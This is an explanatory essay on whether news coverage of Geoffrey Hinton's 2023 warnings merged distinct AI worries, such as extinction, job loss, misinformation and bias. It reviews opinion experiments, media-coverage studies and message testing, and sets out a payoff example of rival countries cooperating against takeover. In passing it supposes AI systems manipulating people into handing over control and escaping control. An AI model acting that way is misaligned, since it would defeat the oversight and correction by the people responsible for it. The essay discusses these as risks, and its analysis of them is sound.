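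The LessWrong forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* used the study to support the claim in its title. That goes a little too far, since most of the increases could be due to chance. Gilardi himself concluded, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

The experiments have limits that matter for Hinton's case. Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and read headlines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of *The New York Times*. They gave their ratings after reading five headlines, which is very different from following months of news. Each group read about only one kind of risk, and nobody read a headline like "Godfather of AI warns of dangers". The experiments therefore don't show how people respond to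 a story that merges extinction with lost jobs and fake videos.

### How much of the news was about extinction

Newspapers can distract readers only with what they print. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, and found 16,312 that described a harm or risk of AI. An article could count towards several categories.

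In North America, 50.9% of these articles mentioned societal risks, such as lost jobs and political manipulation, and 6.7% mentioned existential risks. The worldwide figures were almost the same, at 50.6% and 7.24%. Economic risks alone appeared in about a quarter of the articles worldwide, and discrimination and bias, which Gebru had studied, appeared in 13%, so existential risks got less coverage than either.

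The researchers used the language model GPT-4o to sort the articles. In a sample of 1,060 harms that two people had also sorted, it put 14.6% into a plainly wrong category. Errors like these could easily move a figure by a few percentage points but could hardly close a gap between 51% and 7%.

More seriously, an average over almost three years can hide a spike. Extinction may have dominated the news for a few weeks in May and June 2023, when many people were forming a first opinion of AI. The count also gives a front-page interview the same weight as a paragraph in the business section, and it leaves out newspapers that charge for access, including the one that broke Hinton's story.

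The same researchers used different categories in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), which covers six countries. In the United States, 37.3% of articles about AI's risks mentioned socioeconomic or environmental harm, 31.1% malicious use, 20.0% the safety and failures of AI systems, and 19.5% misinformation. The safety category merges loss of control with problems such as weak chatbot safeguards, so its 20% share doesn't show that loss of control got much more coverage than the researchers' other study found. Within it, left-leaning outlets mostly reported on weaknesses of the chatbot kind, while right-leaning ones reported that AI might wipe out humanity.

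### Attention from people who hand out money

One worry could crowd out another in research funding, as well as in public opinion and news coverage. A foundation with enough money for only ten researchers has to choose how many will study takeover and how many will study bias. If the word "extinction" frightens its directors, people studying bias may lose their grants even if the public worries about bias as much as before.

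The research review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can leave documented harms in a "visibility gap", and treats Hoes and Gilardi's findings as evidence about individuals only. The effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention remain open questions.

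It would be hard to show that talk of extinction caused such a shift. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of the claim that this talk increased hype and investment, which then drew attention from present harms. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, because it could have both brought in the investment and made people worry about where AI was heading. More investment would not necessarily make anybody neglect present harms, either. The paper does accept that technology executives could cause a distraction by resisting regulation while promising to regulate themselves.

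### A remedy for each worry

Merging has a more direct cost when somebody has to decide what to do. Hinton's worries call for different measures, and each measure leaves much of the danger in place:

| Worry | What would reduce it | A case it would not help |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Limits on who can use the most capable systems, and treaties on weapons | A clerk whose employer lawfully replaces her with a chatbot |
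| A public that cannot tell what is true | Provenance, meaning a reliable record of who made a video or photo | A voter who gets a truthful message designed to keep him at home |
| Job loss | Redistribution of the gains, for example through a basic income | A father who gets a call from a cloned voice |
| Loss of control | Alignment research, and testing before release | A village that robot soldiers attack on orders |

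Gebru's concerns need another set of measures. According to West Hawaii Today, she and her co-authors recommended weighing the environmental and financial costs before building a model, and selecting and documenting its training data instead of taking in everything on the web. Documenting the data might not prevent a system from seeking power, and even a perfectly controllable system might turn down Black applicants for mortgages.

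Hinton's own summaries could obscure these differences. On 5 May he tweeted that people should go on developing AI but put "comparable resources into making sure it's safe", Fortune reported. A translator might reasonably take "safe" to mean that AI would not take her job. He was much clearer in a later talk, summarised by dig.watch, in which he asked for specific safety measures for different risks.

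Merging the worries can also spread hopelessness from one to the rest. Hinton told the EmTech audience that he wished he had "a nice simple solution" to AI systems manipulating people into giving them control, but he was not sure there was one. A reader who knows only that the godfather of AI sees no solution to its dangers has little reason to write to her representative about retraining or labels on videos, where governments already have some idea of what to do.

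There is little sign that governments were confused. O'Brien reported that American officials described Vice President Kamala Harris's meeting with AI companies that week as a discussion of both near-term and long-term risks. The European Union was already working on a law that sorts AI systems by how risky they are. Because officials have staff who read more than headlines and most voters don't, the confusion may matter more for what the public demands than for how civil servants draft laws.

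### Why rivals might cooperate against a takeover

The most practical reason to keep the worries separate is Hinton's point that rival countries could cooperate to prevent an AI takeover, because all of them would lose from it. He told Bennett that people had cooperated in the same way to make nuclear war less likely. With other dangers, one country can profit at another's expense.

Suppose, for illustration, that building an AI cyberweapon gains a country 3 points and takes 5 from its rival. If both countries build one, each ends up 2 points worse off than if neither had. But each gains 3 points by building whatever the other does, so a promise not to build is hard to trust.

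Now suppose an AI system escapes control and both countries lose 100 points, whichever one built it. Neither would knowingly release such a system, and each would want the other to learn how to prevent an escape. They could therefore share research on control without giving up an advantage.

Hinton's comparison works less well when the takeover is only a possibility. If racing ahead is worth 8 points to a country and adds a 5% chance of losing control, which would lose each country 100 points, the expected loss is 5 points each. The country that races therefore gains 3 points overall, and its rival loses 5. These are the same numbers as for the cyberweapon, so the temptation is the same. Once the added risk is above 8%, a country loses more than it gains by racing and would do better to stop, even without a treaty. Cooperation therefore depends on how great governments believe the danger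 is, which gives Hinton a good reason to try to convince them that it is serious.

If diplomats negotiated over "the dangers of AI" as one subject, they would tie the issue on which rivals' interests overlap most to weapons that each rival hopes to have. A dispute about drones could then delay an exchange of research that both sides wanted.

### Whether one doubtful warning discredits the others

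A merged warning about AI might fail if readers who find takeover far-fetched also stop listening to "the godfather of AI" about fraud and jobs. Similarly, tenants with a single alarm for fire, gas leaks and burnt toast might disable it after a month of burnt toast. With three separate alarms, they could silence only the one for toast.

Aidan Gomez, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on transformers and runs the AI company Cohere, feared something like this. He told the Associated Press that talk of AI getting hold of nuclear weapons and causing an extinction was "harmful to those real pragmatic policy efforts". Gomez was not a natural opponent of Hinton, who had invested in his company.

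Other critics doubted the motives behind the warnings. Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) described a "credibility problem" in which people on different sides of the debate thought industry leaders were exaggerating the threat to seem both powerful and responsible. Emily Bender, a computational linguist, compared them to a villain in *Scooby-Doo* who needs unmasking. This suspicion fits a chief executive better than Hinton, who had just quit his job at Google.

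The available evidence mostly goes against the idea that doubt about one AI worry spreads to the others. A committee of the British House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and warned policymakers not to let them distract from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee still took cyberattacks, terrorist content and disinformation seriously, and thought that catastrophic risks were unlikely but could not be ruled out.

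Ordinary readers may be less discerning than a parliamentary committee, but in the first experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, people who had read about extinction rated AI as more capable of immediate harm. A better test of the argument about credibility would tell some participants that experts had dismissed the extinction story and then ask how much they worried about fraud. Until researchers run such a test, the argument is plausible but has little evidence to support it.

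### What a shared warning can achieve

There is also a case for reporting the worries as one story. Rapid progress in AI makes all of them worse, and they may also worsen each other. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of existing AI can magnify other threats to humanity. For example, a public that no longer agrees on what is true might refuse to follow advice in a deadly pandemic. The paper describes ways this could happen but does not estimate how likely they are.

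If fast progress is behind all the dangers, slowing it would ease all of them, so a campaigner for a pause loses little by merging them. Hinton thought a pause was unrealistic. Anyone who agrees with him has to find a separate remedy for each danger, and so has more need to tell them apart.

A broad warning can also bring together people who disagree. Gary Marcus had quarrelled with Hinton for years about how AI works, but he sent him a note of appreciation on the day the *Times* article appeared. When the *Daily Mail* asked Marcus for a comment, he sent his draft to Hinton, who replied. Marcus explained in *AI risks, short-term and long* that they still differed on the technical details but had come to agree that the risks were serious and that independent scientists needed a say in what to do.

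Yoshua Bengio told the Associated Press that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton, though he worried that simply saying "We're doomed" would not help. Their shared worry about AI put them on the same side, even though their main concerns differed. Bengio was mainly concerned that people would exploit chatbots to destabilise democracies, carry out cyberattacks and spread disinformation, while Hinton was talking mostly about AI takeover.

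Scientists can support each other's warnings while saying which one they mean, and Marcus and Bengio did so without merging the worries. Marcus put "short-term and long" in his title, and Bengio called both the short-term and the long-term dangers serious in the same sentence.

### Twenty-two words about extinction

The statement Hinton signed on 30 May 2023 is a good test of whether merging the worries did harm, because its organisers deliberately kept it short. The more than 350 initial signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war, but did not specify how AI might cause an extinction. This allowed people who feared a cult with an engineered virus to sign the same statement as people who feared an AI takeover.

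The signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* kept it to 22 words because they did not necessarily agree on what the threat looked like or how to stop it, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that a long menu of proposals "dilutes the message". In the preamble, the organisers acknowledged a "broad spectrum" of risks and said they wanted to make the most severe ones easier to talk about.

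The extinction statement is more precise than a headline about "dangers". It leaves the cause open but specifies the outcome, so a paralegal would not mistake it for a warning about her job. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, Hendrycks also mentioned malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks. But in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Dylan Baker, an engineer at the research institute DAIR, called the statement "self-serving hype" that drew attention away from exploited labour and stolen data.

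Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, consider the statement the most successful effort of its kind at reaching the press and the public, but found little sign that it moved people to act. Online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, and searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides connected with chatbots. Searches are a harsh standard, though, because the statement was also meant to show experts and officials how many of their peers were worried, and it could do that without prompting anyone to search.

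Trippenbach and colleagues then tested which messages might do better. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants chose the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by those about children. Those about existential risk ranked last overall, behind messages about weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health.

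The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and wrote the paper to find out how to mobilise the public. They had argued for messages about everyday harms before they ran the test, so they had some stake in the result. They are also concerned about extinction themselves, which makes it more believable that the extinction theme did badly. But choosing a message in a survey is much easier than writing to a politician, and three messages are a small sample of what could be said about a theme. One odd message about AI as a therapist lowered the whole score for mental health.

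If the ranking is right, the headlines of May 2023 left out the worry most likely to move readers, because they rarely mentioned jobs.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude instead that campaigners should rally people around jobs and children to create "policy demand" for measures against AI's risks in general, including the catastrophic ones. That would merge the worries again, this time as a strategy. A parent who signs a petition about chatbots and children might help pass a law on testing the most powerful models. That law could be a good one and still not affect the chatbot her son uses.
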